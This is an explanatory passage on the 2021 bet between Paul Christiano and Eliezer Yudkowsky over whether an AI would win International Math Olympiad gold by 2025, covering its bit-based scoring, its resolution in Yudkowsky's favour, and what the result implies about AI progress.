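In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed about how soon an AI would win Olympiad gold. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, within the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for such a test. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, though Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's estimate as exactly 16%.

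They staked no money, only "epistemic credit", measured in bits:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

Yudkowsky won the bet with the 2025 results. According to a reader's comment under the post, a market on the question on the forecasting site Manifold resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records earlier confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of 2025, but the July results met both deadlines.

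One bit is modest evidence. An observer who had trusted both men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. One commenter thought even this update was far too large, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely, giving it a 16% chance, though he considered it more likely than Christiano did.

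Christiano separately put the probability that an AI would solve the "hardest problem" at under 4%. He defined this as Problem 6, or Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry or if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 algebra. In 2024 an exception applied, so Problem 3 counted as the hardest. AlphaProof scored nothing on it, though it solved Problem 6. In 2025 Problem 6 counted as the hardest, and both gold-level models failed to solve it.

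Christiano had predicted that one of the four contests would probably suit machines, and that this contest would account for most of the chance of an AI winning gold. The 2025 contest looks like such a case, because it had five fairly easy problems and one very hard one.

The bet is relevant to the speed of AI progress. Christiano wrote that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a hard takeoff is a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities. His probabilities would rise less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, as happened in 2025.

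The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky provides almost no evidence about planning, because its terms concern a score and a date. According to a participant on the market's page, Christiano would have conceded whether the system used formal or ordinary language, so a tree search in Lean and a single chain of thought would have counted the same. Christiano also wrote that the bet had little bearing on "deep facts about intelligence", since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. Someone who believed that gold requires planning and someone who believed that learned patterns are enough could both have given gold a 16% probability, and they would have earned the same credit for their forecasts.
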